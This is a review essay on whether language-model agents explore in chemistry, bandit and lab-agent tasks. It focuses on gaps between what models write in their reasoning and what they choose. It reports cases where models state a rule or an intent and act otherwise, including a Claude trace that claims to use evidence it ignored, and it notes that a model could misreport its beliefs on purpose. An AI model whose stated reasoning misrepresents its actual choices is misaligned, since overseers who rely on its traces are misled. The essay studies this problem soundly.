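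A separate judge prompt scored each trace from 0 to 1 for intent to explore. Because exploration is easier and more common early in a campaign, the researchers corrected the scores and the three measures for the round, then correlated them across 13,550 traces from reasoning models and agents. For the reasoning models without a tool, intent did not correlate with novelty or rarity and had only a weak positive correlation with coverage gain.

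### How both findings can be true

The 94% concerns single values, while novelty concerns whole combinations. In a printed trace from a Qwen3.5 agent, the statistical tool recommends combinations with PPhMe2, a ligand the model describes as unexplored. The model already has two PPhMe2 runs in its batch and decides against a third. It fills the remaining places with X-Phos, a ligand that has already performed well, and describes the batch as balanced. All five runs use the same concentration, and four use the same base. This is successful exploration by the hypothesis count, because the model named an untested ligand and selected it, but a new ligand in familiar conditions scores low on novelty.

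This also fits the weak correlation with coverage gain, the measure that directly counts new values.

The two findings also measure different things. Exploration is mentioned in 92% of traces, so its presence alone can't distinguish one batch from another. The correlation depends on the degree of intent to explore, which is harder to judge. On one model and one dataset, three judges' intent scores correlated fairly well with one another, at 0.71 to 0.84. But the main judge's score correlated at only 0.24 with the number of exploratory hypotheses that a different prompt extracted from the same traces. Measurement error may therefore explain some of the missing correlation with behaviour, but probably not all of it, since the same kind of score did correlate with behaviour once the models had a tool.

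### Value-seeking and uncertainty-seeking choices

Low novelty doesn't identify the rule behind the choices. Akke and colleagues therefore fitted a model of choice, adapted from work on how people choose between two slot machines. After each round, a Gaussian process (a standard surrogate model) predicts a result $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for every candidate. The probability of choosing candidate $x$ is then taken to be proportional to

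$$\exp\big(V\mu(x) + U\sigma(x)\big),$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in units of their standard deviations. The researchers estimated $V$ and $U$ by comparing each actual pick with 64 random candidates that the model had passed over. A high $V$ means that a policy goes for good predicted results, and a high $U$ means that it goes for uncertain ones.

In blind mode, where the prompt contains no chemistry, the reasoning models had a $V$ of about 2.3 and a $U$ of about −2.8. If two candidates have the same predicted yield and one is a standard deviation more uncertain, the odds of choosing the more uncertain one are about 1 to 16. That candidate would need a predicted yield about 1.2 standard deviations higher to be equally likely to be chosen.

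Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound scored highest on the uncertainty scale. Greedy search scored near the bottom, as did directed evolution, which randomly changes one component of the best combination so far. The reasoning models scored below every policy that uses a surrogate's predictions, including greedy search. With reasoning off, the models scored level with directed evolution or below it. Yet turning reasoning on brought their proposals closer to the tested combinations, and only directed evolution's proposals were closer.

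A model can have a negative $U$ without estimating uncertainty and avoiding it. Directed evolution never calculates an uncertainty, but it scores low because it stays one step from a tested point. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, $\sigma$ depends on which combinations have been tested and not on their results. Low $U$ and low novelty therefore largely reflect the same tendency of the models to pick close to what is already in the prompt, which Akke and colleagues call "context-stickiness". When they varied the surrogate's settings, the ordering of policies on the uncertainty scale barely changed.

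### An instruction, a tool and a missing table

The researchers then tried to change this behaviour by adding a sentence to each round's prompt that told the model to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty as well as improving results. They ran all five models with this prompt on all seven datasets. Novelty, rarity and coverage gain did not change significantly. $U$ rose slightly in blind mode, by 0.04 to 0.44, and the change in default mode was compatible with zero.

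The agents' statistical tool helped more. It lets the model choose whether to rank candidates by predicted result, upper confidence bound or expected improvement. Agents with this tool closed about half the gap on the uncertainty scale between the reasoning models and the uncertainty-based policies. Their stated intent to explore now correlated positively with all three measures, but their novelty only matched that of greedy search.

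*Reasoning BO* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the statistics a larger role. Bayesian optimisation proposes five candidates and the reasoning model selects three. The paper reports better yields than ordinary Bayesian optimisation on direct arylation, but it gives two different pairs of figures (60.7% against 25.2%, and 94.4% against 76.6%), so the size of the gain is unclear. It doesn't measure exploration separately from yield.

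In one intervention, Akke and colleagues removed the table of past results from the agent's prompt, so the agent could learn from the data only through the tool. Its $U$ rose to about the level of a Thompson sampler, and the correlation between stated and actual exploration strengthened. The similarity to a Thompson sampler is only in the weight on uncertainty. The fitted model leaves out the term that would distinguish Thompson sampling from an upper confidence bound, so the result doesn't establish that the agent was doing Thompson sampling.

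The researchers also turned off the tool's filters in the runs without the history table. These filters normally let an agent include or exclude particular values, but agents without the table kept imposing the same restrictions because they couldn't see what they had filtered out before. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers ran all four combinations with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The blind-mode results below are 95% intervals, with levels in the first row and changes from it in the others.

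| Agent | Uncertainty weight $U$ | Novelty relative to chance | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and filters | −2.09 to −1.59 | −0.32 to −0.20 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Filters off | +0.04 to +0.48 | 0.00 to +0.03 | −0.03 to +0.06 |
| History removed | +0.43 to +1.27 | +0.03 to +0.07 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
| Both changes | +0.48 to +1.40 | +0.03 to +0.06 | −0.02 to +0.05 |

Most of the effect comes from removing the table, and little from the filters. But Akke and colleagues overstate the result when they write that removing the context "removes the failure mode". Novelty rose by only about 0.05, from about 0.26 below chance to about 0.21 below. An upper-confidence-bound policy scored about 0.15 below chance, so the agents without history were still more conservative than that policy.

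The shift may also have a more mechanical explanation. An agent that can't see any results has little besides its prior knowledge and the tool's ranking to guide it, so it will probably submit much of what the tool recommends. Its choices would then resemble a statistical policy because the tool, which is one, made most of them. Akke and colleagues reply that the correlation with stated intent also strengthened, which suggests a change in behaviour. But that could be mechanical too, since an agent that writes about exploring can select the ranking that rewards uncertainty and leave the rest to the tool. The experiment shows that the table affects how these agents behave, but not that a model choosing by itself would explore well without the table.

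### Whether the intent is sincere

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models "sincerely intend to explore" but lack the competence to find the informative experiments. They contrast this with slot-machine tasks, where models can work out the right choice and then make a different one. Further training narrows this gap between reasoning and action.

The tool provides the best evidence for their reading. A model may be unable to work out which of 1,728 combinations is most uncertain, but it can ask software for a ranking that favours uncertainty. Once such a ranking is available, talk of exploration goes with actual exploration, which suggests that the talk is not empty.

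The failed instruction is weaker evidence. The argument is that telling a model to explore should fix a lack of intention but not a lack of ability. But nearly every trace already mentioned exploration, so the instruction had little left to change. The result would also look the same if what the models wrote about exploration had no influence on their picks. Akke and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one such instruction, which can't support a stronger claim.

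The text is not enough to support the word "sincerely", which would apply only if a commitment to exploring helped cause the picks. The prompt describes an active-learning campaign, asks the model to "maximize discovery potential" and requires a passage on strategy. A model might write about exploration in response to that wording, regardless of what it picks. It could also choose a batch for other reasons and then describe the less familiar runs as exploratory.

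A third possibility is that the model uses "exploration" as many bench chemists would, to mean trying a new ligand while holding everything else constant. In that case its choices match its stated plan, and the gap between stated and actual exploration comes from two meanings of the word. For many individual hypotheses, I find this at least as plausible as a failure of competence, though it wouldn't also explain the low coverage.

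To help separate these explanations, a researcher could delete or reverse the passages about exploration in the open-weight models' traces and see whether the batch changes.

It is also uncertain how much the conservatism hurts performance. Removing the history made no clear difference to performance in either prompt mode. The researchers expected removing it to help most on datasets where uncertainty-guided search beats local search. The correlation was 0.6 in that direction, but with only seven datasets its interval ran from −0.25 to 0.96. Staying close to a good result may be a reasonable policy on some of these problems.

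### A study in which language models explore more

MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*. They compared 18 language models with six versions of Bayesian optimisation on six reaction datasets, running each method for 20 campaigns of 20 iterations. The leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single objective. By the paper's measure, most of the language models also explored more than Bayesian optimisation on most datasets.

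That measure is Shannon entropy, which is high when a campaign spreads its choices evenly over the available options. If a parameter has $n$ options and a campaign uses option $j$ in a fraction $P_j$ of its experiments, the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{\sum_j P_j \log_2 P_j}{\log_2 n}.$$

It is 0 if the campaign always uses one option and 1 if it uses all of them equally. MacKnight and colleagues average it over the parameters.

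Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the experiments or how they combine options. Suppose a chemist with three ligands and three temperatures runs A at 90 °C, A at 105, B at 105, B at 120, C at 120 and C at 90. She changes one thing at a time, so every run after the first has a novelty of 0.5. She has used each ligand twice and each temperature twice, so her entropy is 1, the maximum. If she had begun with A at 90, B at 105 and C at 120, the second and third runs would each have had a novelty of 1, but the entropy of the six runs would still have been 1. A model can therefore score high on MacKnight and colleagues' entropy measure and low on novelty.

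This removes much of the conflict, but some remains. Coverage gain, like entropy, counts single options, and Akke and colleagues found that their reasoning models covered even less of the search space than directed evolution. High entropy and low coverage are hard to reconcile if both describe language models in general. The choice of comparison methods may explain part of the discrepancy, because a language model can have higher entropy than one Bayesian optimiser and still have low entropy compared with random choice. The two studies also used different models, budgets and optimisers. Akke and colleagues used the statistical model published with each dataset where it performed well, whereas MacKnight and colleagues used one general software package throughout.

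The performance results also need care, because random sampling reached a median of almost 100% conversion on one of the six datasets, which left little room for any method to do better. MacKnight and colleagues collected a written rationale for every suggestion but didn't compare the rationales with the choices, so their study doesn't test whether stated intent matches behaviour. Both groups have published their campaigns, so anyone could calculate novelty for one set and entropy for the other.

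### When the results are shuffled

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) found that the content of past results hardly mattered, which is surprising if past results influence the models so strongly. The models searched for genes that affect a chosen property of a cell when switched off. Each campaign had five rounds of 128 genes, from a pool of more than 18,000. In one condition, the model received the true results. In the other, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene appeared with another gene's outcome.

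| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average hits | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True results | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| Shuffled results | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42.0 | 33.8 | 57.6 |
| Random selection | 23.8 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 34.6 |

Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, also did not benefit from true results. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models choose genes from prior knowledge and ignore the feedback. The comparison with random selection supports the claim about prior knowledge, since Claude found many more hits than chance on most of the datasets even when its feedback was false.

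Akke and colleagues propose another explanation. Shuffling changes the outcomes but not the genes in the prompt, so a model that picks genes close to those listed would behave much the same. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that models over-react to results. False results should lead a model that over-reacts to the wrong genes, and its score should fall unless true results were of little use to it. It is also less clear what staying close means here, because a gene isn't a combination of components that a model can change one at a time. Akke and colleagues removed the history but did not shuffle it, so they have not tested their explanation directly.

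The feedback may also have changed which genes the models chose without changing the number of hits. Gupta and colleagues report only hits, averaged over five runs, so their results can't rule this out. Comparing the genes selected under true and shuffled feedback would settle it. The models are also old, and none was a reasoning model in the sense used here, so the result may not carry over to the models that Akke and colleagues tested.

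Gupta and colleagues also tested a hybrid method of their own with and without a written reflection and research plan before the answer. In this method, the language model names a few promising genes and software adds similar ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the version with written reasoning found more hits on all five gene datasets, for example 163 against 138 on IL2. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it found fewer on all five, including 159 against 179 on IL2. Asking for the reasoning seems to have changed which genes the models named, but it did not consistently improve the results.

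## Correct calculations followed by a different choice in slot-machine tasks

A model optimising a chemical reaction may fail to explore because it can't work out which of a thousand combinations would be most informative. A multi-armed bandit task, named after a row of slot machines, removes most of that difficulty. The player has a limited number of trials to choose among several options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown. Each trial reveals only the chosen arm's payoff. This is about the simplest repeated experiment, with no chemistry to recall and no components to combine. Researchers usually score players by regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best arm.

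Early language models explored badly in slot-machine tasks. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 gave up on the best button early and never returned to it. The only configuration that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a ready-made summary of how often the model had pressed each button and what it had paid on average. Without the summary, it failed. GPT-4 may have made mistakes when it had to summarise the history itself, or it may have done the sums correctly and then ignored them.

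### The upper-confidence-bound rule

To separate these possibilities, researchers need a rule that a model can write out and they can check. The upper confidence bound is such a rule, and in a bandit its bonus for uncertainty depends only on counts:

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average payoff of button $a$ so far, $n_a$ the number of times the player has pressed it, and $t$ the total number of presses. The player presses the button with the highest bound. Here is the calculation after eleven presses:

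| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Any other | 0 | unknown | infinite | infinite |

Under the rule, the player must press every untried button once before choosing between blue and green, because a button with a count of zero has an infinite bound. Green's bound is currently slightly higher than blue's. If the player pressed green again and received exactly its average, green's bound would drop to 1.58 and blue's would rise to 1.60, so blue would have the higher bound even though it pays less on average.

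### How "knowing" and "doing" were scored

The history in the table comes from an experiment in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write down the rule, compute the bound for every button and choose accordingly. The model made 3,200 decisions, 50 in each of 64 slot-machine tasks. Gemma 2 has no trained thinking phase, so its text is a prompted trace.

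To score "knowing", the researchers extracted the bounds from the written rationale and recomputed the true ones from the history. They counted a rationale as correct if the same button had the highest bound in both sets. They didn't require exact values because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots.

To score "doing", they compared the button the model pressed with the true bounds. A choice was optimal if it had the highest bound of all, and greedy if it had the highest bound only among buttons the model had already tried. Anything else counted as "other".

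The rationales were correct 87% of the time (89% in the appendix). According to the main text, 58% of choices after a correct rationale were greedy and 21% were optimal, though the introduction gives the greedy share as 64%. The 58% and 21% may be shares of all decisions, since the paper describes the 87% as the sum of the row that contains them. In that case, about 67% of correct rationales led to a greedy choice and 24% to an optimal one. Either way, greedy choices outnumber optimal ones by almost three to one.

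### Untried buttons

A choice can count as greedy only while at least one button is untried. Once the model has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, so choosing it counts as optimal. Every time Gemma made a greedy choice, it therefore passed over a button it had never pressed.

This also makes the 87% less impressive, because while any button is untried, finding the highest bound only requires noticing a count of zero. Gemma's answer for the history in the table shows how little the rest of the calculation matters. It gave blue a bound of 1.17 and green 1.47, both wrong, and correctly gave the other buttons infinite bounds. It then wrote that green had the highest bound and pressed green. Its closing explanation described the untried buttons as high priority but called green's bound "high enough to warrant another try".

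In this example, the action matches the trace's conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the calculation. A judge model that compared the stated choice with the actual one would find agreement, and a judge that looked for a strategy would find the upper-confidence-bound rule, named and correctly written out. Neither would detect that the model had played greedily. Schmied and colleagues don't count how often the mismatch occurs inside the trace and how often it occurs between the trace and the action. In both cases the named procedure doesn't determine the choice, and a researcher can find that out only by comparing the choice with the one the procedure would produce.

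Comparing a model's choice with its calculations is easy in a slot-machine task because anyone can recompute the bounds. For a reaction, the researcher needs a surrogate model, and an apparent mismatch could come from an error in the surrogate.

Models can sometimes do better by departing from the rule. With 20 buttons and 50 steps, the 9B and 27B Gemma models had lower regret than the rule, which uses 20 of its 50 presses to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the small number of steps. The models still failed to follow the procedure they had been told to use, but favoring buttons that have already given rewards can be sensible when there are few steps.

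### Whether training closes the gap

Schmied and colleagues report that reinforcement learning narrows the gap, but their evidence is indirect because they measured the gap only in the 27B model, which they did not train. They trained the 2B and 9B models on the models' own written reasoning, with the payoffs as the reward, and regret fell for both. The 2B model's coverage, the share of buttons it tried at least once, rose by 12% in games with ten buttons. Adding a one-point reward for trying each new button raised coverage from 50% under ordinary training to 70%. Lower regret alone doesn't show that the gap narrowed, because a model can also lower its regret by playing more greedily, which *When Greedy Wins* (2025) examines in bandit-trained models.

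*PaperGuide* (2026) measured how often a 7B model acted on its own correct reasoning, before and after it was trained to read scientific papers more efficiently. In a three-armed bandit task, the original Qwen2.5 model reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and acted on that reasoning in 41.6% of those. After training, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Random choice would match the correct arm a third of the time, so the original model followed its correct calculations only a little more often than chance, and the trained model still chose a different arm after about half of them.

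Schmied and colleagues also trained models to imitate an expert that follows the upper-confidence-bound rule. One set of training examples included the expert's calculations and the other only its choices. Models trained on either set came close to the expert's regret. A model can therefore learn to choose well without writing the kind of calculation that Gemma 2 27B wrote before choosing badly. Under reinforcement learning, though, the 2B model trained without written reasoning barely matched the untrained model that was allowed to reason.

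### Reasoning models and human players

Gemma 2 is an old model, and reasoning models play better. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several reasoning models against people on two bandit tasks from psychology. One has two arms with fixed average payoffs and lasts ten rounds. The other has four arms whose payoffs drift over 300 rounds, so a player has to keep rechecking arms that used to be poor.

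Zhang and colleagues inferred strategy from the choices, not from the traces. They used a choice model like the one Akke and colleagues fitted, with an extra term for repetition. The probability of choosing arm $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\beta\,[\,Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho\, I_k\,]\big),$$

where $Q_k$ is the estimated payoff, $S_k$ the uncertainty about it, and $I_k$ is 1 if the player chose the same arm last time and 0 otherwise. A low $\beta$ means that choices are largely random. The weight on uncertainty, $\phi$, measures what psychologists call directed exploration, and a high $\rho$ means that the player tends to repeat itself.

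More thinking raised $\phi$ in both tasks. In the two-armed task, o3-mini's directed exploration exceeded the human level, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's approached it. In the drifting task, both models showed almost no directed exploration, far below the human level. Thinking still greatly reduced their regret in that task, so a model can earn much more without adopting the strategy people use.

Choices don't identify a strategy with certainty either. In Zhang and colleagues' first analysis, o3-mini appeared to explore readily. They also fitted a second model, which measures how fast a player's exploration fades, and in that analysis o3-mini explored too little and settled too early on whichever arm was leading.

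Some newer models also tend to stick with the same arm after it fails to pay out when their output has little randomness. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two arms each paid out about a quarter of the time. After a trial without a payout, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched arms only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the choice of evidence from its interpretation. In their task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with no payoff, and then names the biased one. The researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence the player had collected. The loss from poor interpretation is the difference between this rate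 and the player's own success rate. The loss from poor sampling is the difference between the ideal reasoner's rate and the success rate of an ideal player who also chose the evidence.

Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from interpretation by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Every model sampled worse than the human players, although several interpreted the evidence as well as people did. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, but its sampling improved less than its interpretation. Akke and colleagues similarly found that models' plans to explore yield little information, but poor sampling in this game isn't caused by too little exploration, because the best policy is to keep pressing the button that already looks most likely to be biased.

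Schmied and colleagues scored written calculations against the choices that followed them, but none of these three studies does. Two others come closer, although neither uses slot-machine tasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* measured how much value gpt-oss-20b lost by not choosing the best move under its own estimated beliefs and preferences. Reasoning reduced that loss from 0.47 to 0.27 on the paper's scale. The researchers also stopped the trace at many points and forced the model to choose. In all but one of the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the model's preferred move had settled before the announcement, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

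*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested agents on a full benchmark and asked them separate factual questions about each situation. Every strong system, including a reasoning model, erred mainly by failing to act on facts it knew. These failures had several different causes, including failing to combine facts, being drawn to irrelevant cues and choosing the wrong next sub-goal. The gap between knowing and acting therefore also occurs outside bandit tasks and in newer models.

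### Choices that contain more than the stated belief

Conversely, a choice can reflect information that the stated belief leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this in medical diagnosis. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

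Suppose the model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability of illness but diagnoses only the first group as ill, and the first group turns out to be ill more often. The model must have used information about those patients that its stated probability left out, because otherwise the diagnosis wouldn't help predict who was ill among patients given the same probability. This test needs no assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

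Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The stated beliefs failed it in all 16 combinations of task and model setup. To gauge the size of the failures, the researchers measured how much knowing the model's action reduced the squared error in predicting the true condition. The average reduction was 15% for Llama and about 5 to 6% for the others, and it was clearly above zero in only eight combinations. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception, in Llama. For the stronger models, a stated probability is therefore a decent but incomplete guide to what those models will do.

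Passing such a test would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting on purpose, as Yamin and colleagues point out. They asked models for their beliefs directly, in a fresh conversation, whereas the reaction and protein study took beliefs from text that models wrote while choosing. Applying the same test to beliefs that a judge reads from the trace of the decision would show whether the trace contains the information missing from the direct answer.

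## Hypotheses, tests and revisions in the traces of laboratory agents

A chemist with an unknown sample has to think of possible explanations, design tests that separate them and drop the ones that fail, whereas in a slot-machine task the experimenter supplies the options and a formula identifies the best one. LamaLab's *Corral* is a software framework that gives language-model agents tasks like the chemist's. In April 2026 its developers, a team that includes Kevin Jablonka in Jena and N. M. Anoop Krishnan in Delhi, reported on more than 25,000 runs and looked for hypotheses, tests and revisions in a sample of the traces. They found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%. They concluded that current agents execute scientific workflows but don't reason scientifically.

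The Corral study covers three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in two scaffolds, one that uses the ReAct format and one that lets the model call tools without writing a thought first. The tasks come from eight domains, four of which mostly involve carrying out a procedure: running molecular simulations, building catalyst surfaces, training a model to predict material properties, and operating a real atomic force microscope. A fifth is planning a chemical synthesis. The other three require the agent to infer something hidden, such as a molecule from its spectra, a circuit from resistance measurements, or the ions in a solution.

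### Finding the ions in a solution

In the ion task, the agent receives a solution of unknown cations (positively charged ions, mostly of metals) and has to identify them. It can add reagents, filter off solids, measure acidity, test a sample in a flame, and look up the possible ions and the colours they produce. Software calculates each observation from thermodynamic data, so the agent can try combinations that nobody scripted. The sample is limited, and each flame test uses 1 mL of it. The easiest level has three to five common candidates, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike.

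Suppose a chemist adds chloride and a white solid forms. Either silver or lead could produce it, so repeating the chloride test would only waste sample. Her next test should give different results for the two metals. Ammonia does, because it dissolves silver chloride but leaves a white solid if the metal is lead. If the solid dissolves completely, she should drop lead as an explanation. If she has sample to spare, she could confirm silver with a test of another kind, such as adding chromate, which gives a red-brown solid with silver and a yellow one with lead. She should also test the filtered liquid, which may still contain other ions.

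In the ReAct format, Claude solved 60% of the easiest ion tasks and 28% of the hardest. GPT-4o solved 6% of the easiest and none of the hardest, and GPT-OSS solved 16% and 2%. These scores alone don't show whether the agents chose poor tests, misread the results of good ones or failed to revise their hypotheses.

### Turning a trace into a graph

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turned the traces into graphs in two passes, the first of which labelled the steps. The methods section lists six labels: hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update and commitment. But in the judge's printed instructions, an update is a link from one hypothesis to its replacement, and the final answer has its own label. A judgment is an interpretation of a result. A commitment is an answer the agent won't revise even though the evidence doesn't fully support it. The judge may infer a commitment from the agent's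 behaviour.

In the second pass, the judge links the steps. A hypothesis can lead to a test, a test to evidence, and evidence to a judgment. Evidence or a judgment can also contradict a hypothesis. The judge has to support every label and link with a quotation from the trace.

Here is part of one graph, from a run in which Claude tried to identify a molecule from its spectra:

| Step in the trace | Label | Link |
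|---|---|---|
| The compound is an isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | |
| Simulate the spectrum of that ester | Test | Produces the evidence below |
| One signal comes from six hydrogens in the simulation but three in the experiment | Evidence | Informs the judgment below |
| "So this isn't isopropyl ester" | Judgment | Contradicts the hypothesis |
| Simulations can be wrong, and the other signals fit | Judgment | |
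| Submit the isopropyl ester | Commitment | |

No link runs from the hypothesis to a replacement, a pattern the researchers call a contradiction without repair. They defined seven productive patterns and eleven breakdowns, and software searches each graph for them.

### How often the patterns occur

The main results are below. Each figure is the share of traces that contain the pattern.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
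|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Claim never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief update in the whole trace | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The percentages are based on 626 graphed traces (619 according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*), not all 25,000 runs. These traces all come from the ReAct scaffold, because only ReAct runs contain written reasoning at each step.

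The third and fourth rows add up to between 95% and 99% for each model, so nearly every trace with an update also counts as a revision after refutation. The low revision rate therefore adds little to the finding that most traces contain no update.

The per-model figures also conflict with another passage in the same appendix, which puts revision after refutation at 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, and evidence not taken up at 88% for both. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the annotation. Their revision rates differ tenfold, which shows how much the result can depend on the details of the method.

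The researchers report that breakdowns outnumber productive patterns in every domain and at every difficulty level, and that the frequencies hardly change as tasks get harder. They infer that agents apply the same habits whatever the problem demands. But a graph can match eleven kinds of breakdown and only seven productive patterns, so breakdowns have more chances to be counted. In the per-model results, the average productive pattern appears in 36% of Claude's traces and the average breakdown in 30%. The averages for GPT-4o are 36% and 29%, and only GPT-OSS has the reverse (16% and 24%). The difficulty levels also cover different mixtures of tasks, because only the microscope tasks have a fourth level and several domains have just two.

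Some of the breakdowns are faults in some tasks but not in others. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. Claude succeeded every time in the catalyst-surface tasks, so a trace with no belief update may just record a procedure that worked. In the ion task, an agent that tests nothing beyond its first guess is more likely to be making a mistake.

### Breakdowns defined by a missing link

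In the isopropyl ester example, a reader can find both the sentence that rejects the hypothesis and the submission that ignores that rejection. Contradictions like this appear in 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS's. Software detects the three most frequent breakdowns, by contrast, from missing links in the graph. Evidence counts as not taken up if nothing follows from it, a claim counts as untested if no test is attached to it, and a belief counts as fixed if no hypothesis leads to another. If the judge overlooks a link, the software can therefore count sound reasoning as a breakdown.

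The method is likely to miss links for several reasons. The judge is instructed to leave out any link it is uncertain about. It also reads a long trace in windows of 20 messages, each starting 15 messages after the one before. If the second pass sees only its own window, it can't link a result to a judgment 20 messages later, and it may miss links between messages only six apart. An average run in the ion task contains about 39 messages from the agent.

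In a ReAct run, a tool call normally returns an observation, and the rules label every observation as evidence. Tests that produced no evidence should therefore be rare, but the graphs contain at least one in 41% of Claude's traces. Some may be tests that Claude planned but never carried out. Others probably did produce evidence that the judge failed to link to them, so this category gives some idea of how often the judge missed links.

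The rule about observations can also inflate the 68% directly. When an agent writes a file, the confirmation counts as evidence, though the agent has no reason to discuss it. According to Science News, the 68% is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, so longer runs offer more chances for this to happen. If an agent left 5% of observations unused, it would ignore evidence at least once in 23% of runs with five observations and 64% of runs with twenty. Claude usually solved the most tasks and made the most tool calls, so its high rate of unused evidence may partly reflect how much evidence it collected.

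To check the judge, three experts reviewed its labels and links on 25 traces. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of items and with the judge on 95.7%. The experts marked nearly all the items as correct, so the check mainly tests whether the judge's labels and links are right. It doesn't measure how many the judge left out, and the most frequent breakdowns depend on that. The experts hardly agreed about which items were wrong. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.07, though it is hard to interpret when almost every item falls in one category.

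Automated checks found more than 20,000 supporting quotations that didn't match the trace word for word. The researchers flagged the labels and links that relied on these quotations but kept them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged its own traces alongside those of two competitors. It may follow its own style of reasoning more easily and so find more revisions there. But it didn't simply favour itself, since it also recorded more unused evidence in its own traces than in the others'.

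A separate analysis that didn't use a judge model gives better support for the researchers' conclusion. Experts hand-labelled the steps of 773 traces from Claude and GPT-4o, across both scaffolds. They marked 1,465 places where an agent repeated tool calls without using new information, and only 176 where it recognised a dead end and changed its approach. One expert labelled each trace, so the study provides no agreement rate for these labels, but the counts don't depend on whether software found a link. The counts suggest that the agents often failed to learn from their results, even if 68% and 26% are poor estimates of how often.

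### When no revision appears in the text

Even a perfect graph would capture only the reasoning that the agent wrote down. When a trace contains no written revision, the researchers infer that the agent didn't revise. The strength of that inference depends on how reliably agents write down a change of mind. Updates appear in 29% of traces, but if agents mentioned a revision in only half of the traces where they made one, the true figure would be 58%.

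One of the study's examples shows how a revision can be missing from the graph. GPT-4o was simulating silicon and needed a file that describes the forces between atoms. It mistook a directory called SW for the file and put the directory's path into its script. The researchers present this as a belief that the agent never revised, because the trace contains six hypotheses with no links between them. But in a later run, after several errors and rewrites, the script pointed to a file called Si.sw inside that directory. That run failed because atoms went missing from the simulation, which is a different problem. GPT-4o had corrected its mistake about the file without stating a new hypothesis. Under the judge's instructions, correcting a typing error in a tool call does not count as a hypothesis, which may be why the graph has no update.

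In another example, Claude wrote that it was using evidence that it did not use. It requested possible structures for a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received 20, including the correct one. It later wrote that it was going back to this list to focus on certain candidates, but it then simulated methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which has only 16 carbon atoms and so can't have come from a list of molecules with 18. In the researchers' graph, the list is labeled as evidence not taken up. The label is right, but the simulation call is better evidence for it than the missing link in the graph.

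In both cases, the actions show what the text leaves unclear. The ion task would allow the same check on a large scale. After each result, software could work out which ions remain possible and whether the next reagent would separate them. It could also check whether the final answer includes an ion that the results had ruled out. An agent that consistently chose separating tests and dropped excluded ions would be revising its beliefs, whatever it wrote. The researchers have published the traces, so others could try this.

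Other work also suggests that agents don't automatically write revisions down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its work and moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, but never wrote out a belief and updated it. Under a protocol that required explicit beliefs, each change became visible and was tied to a piece of evidence. This contrast shows that the format of the task can explain why an agent doesn't write down an update.

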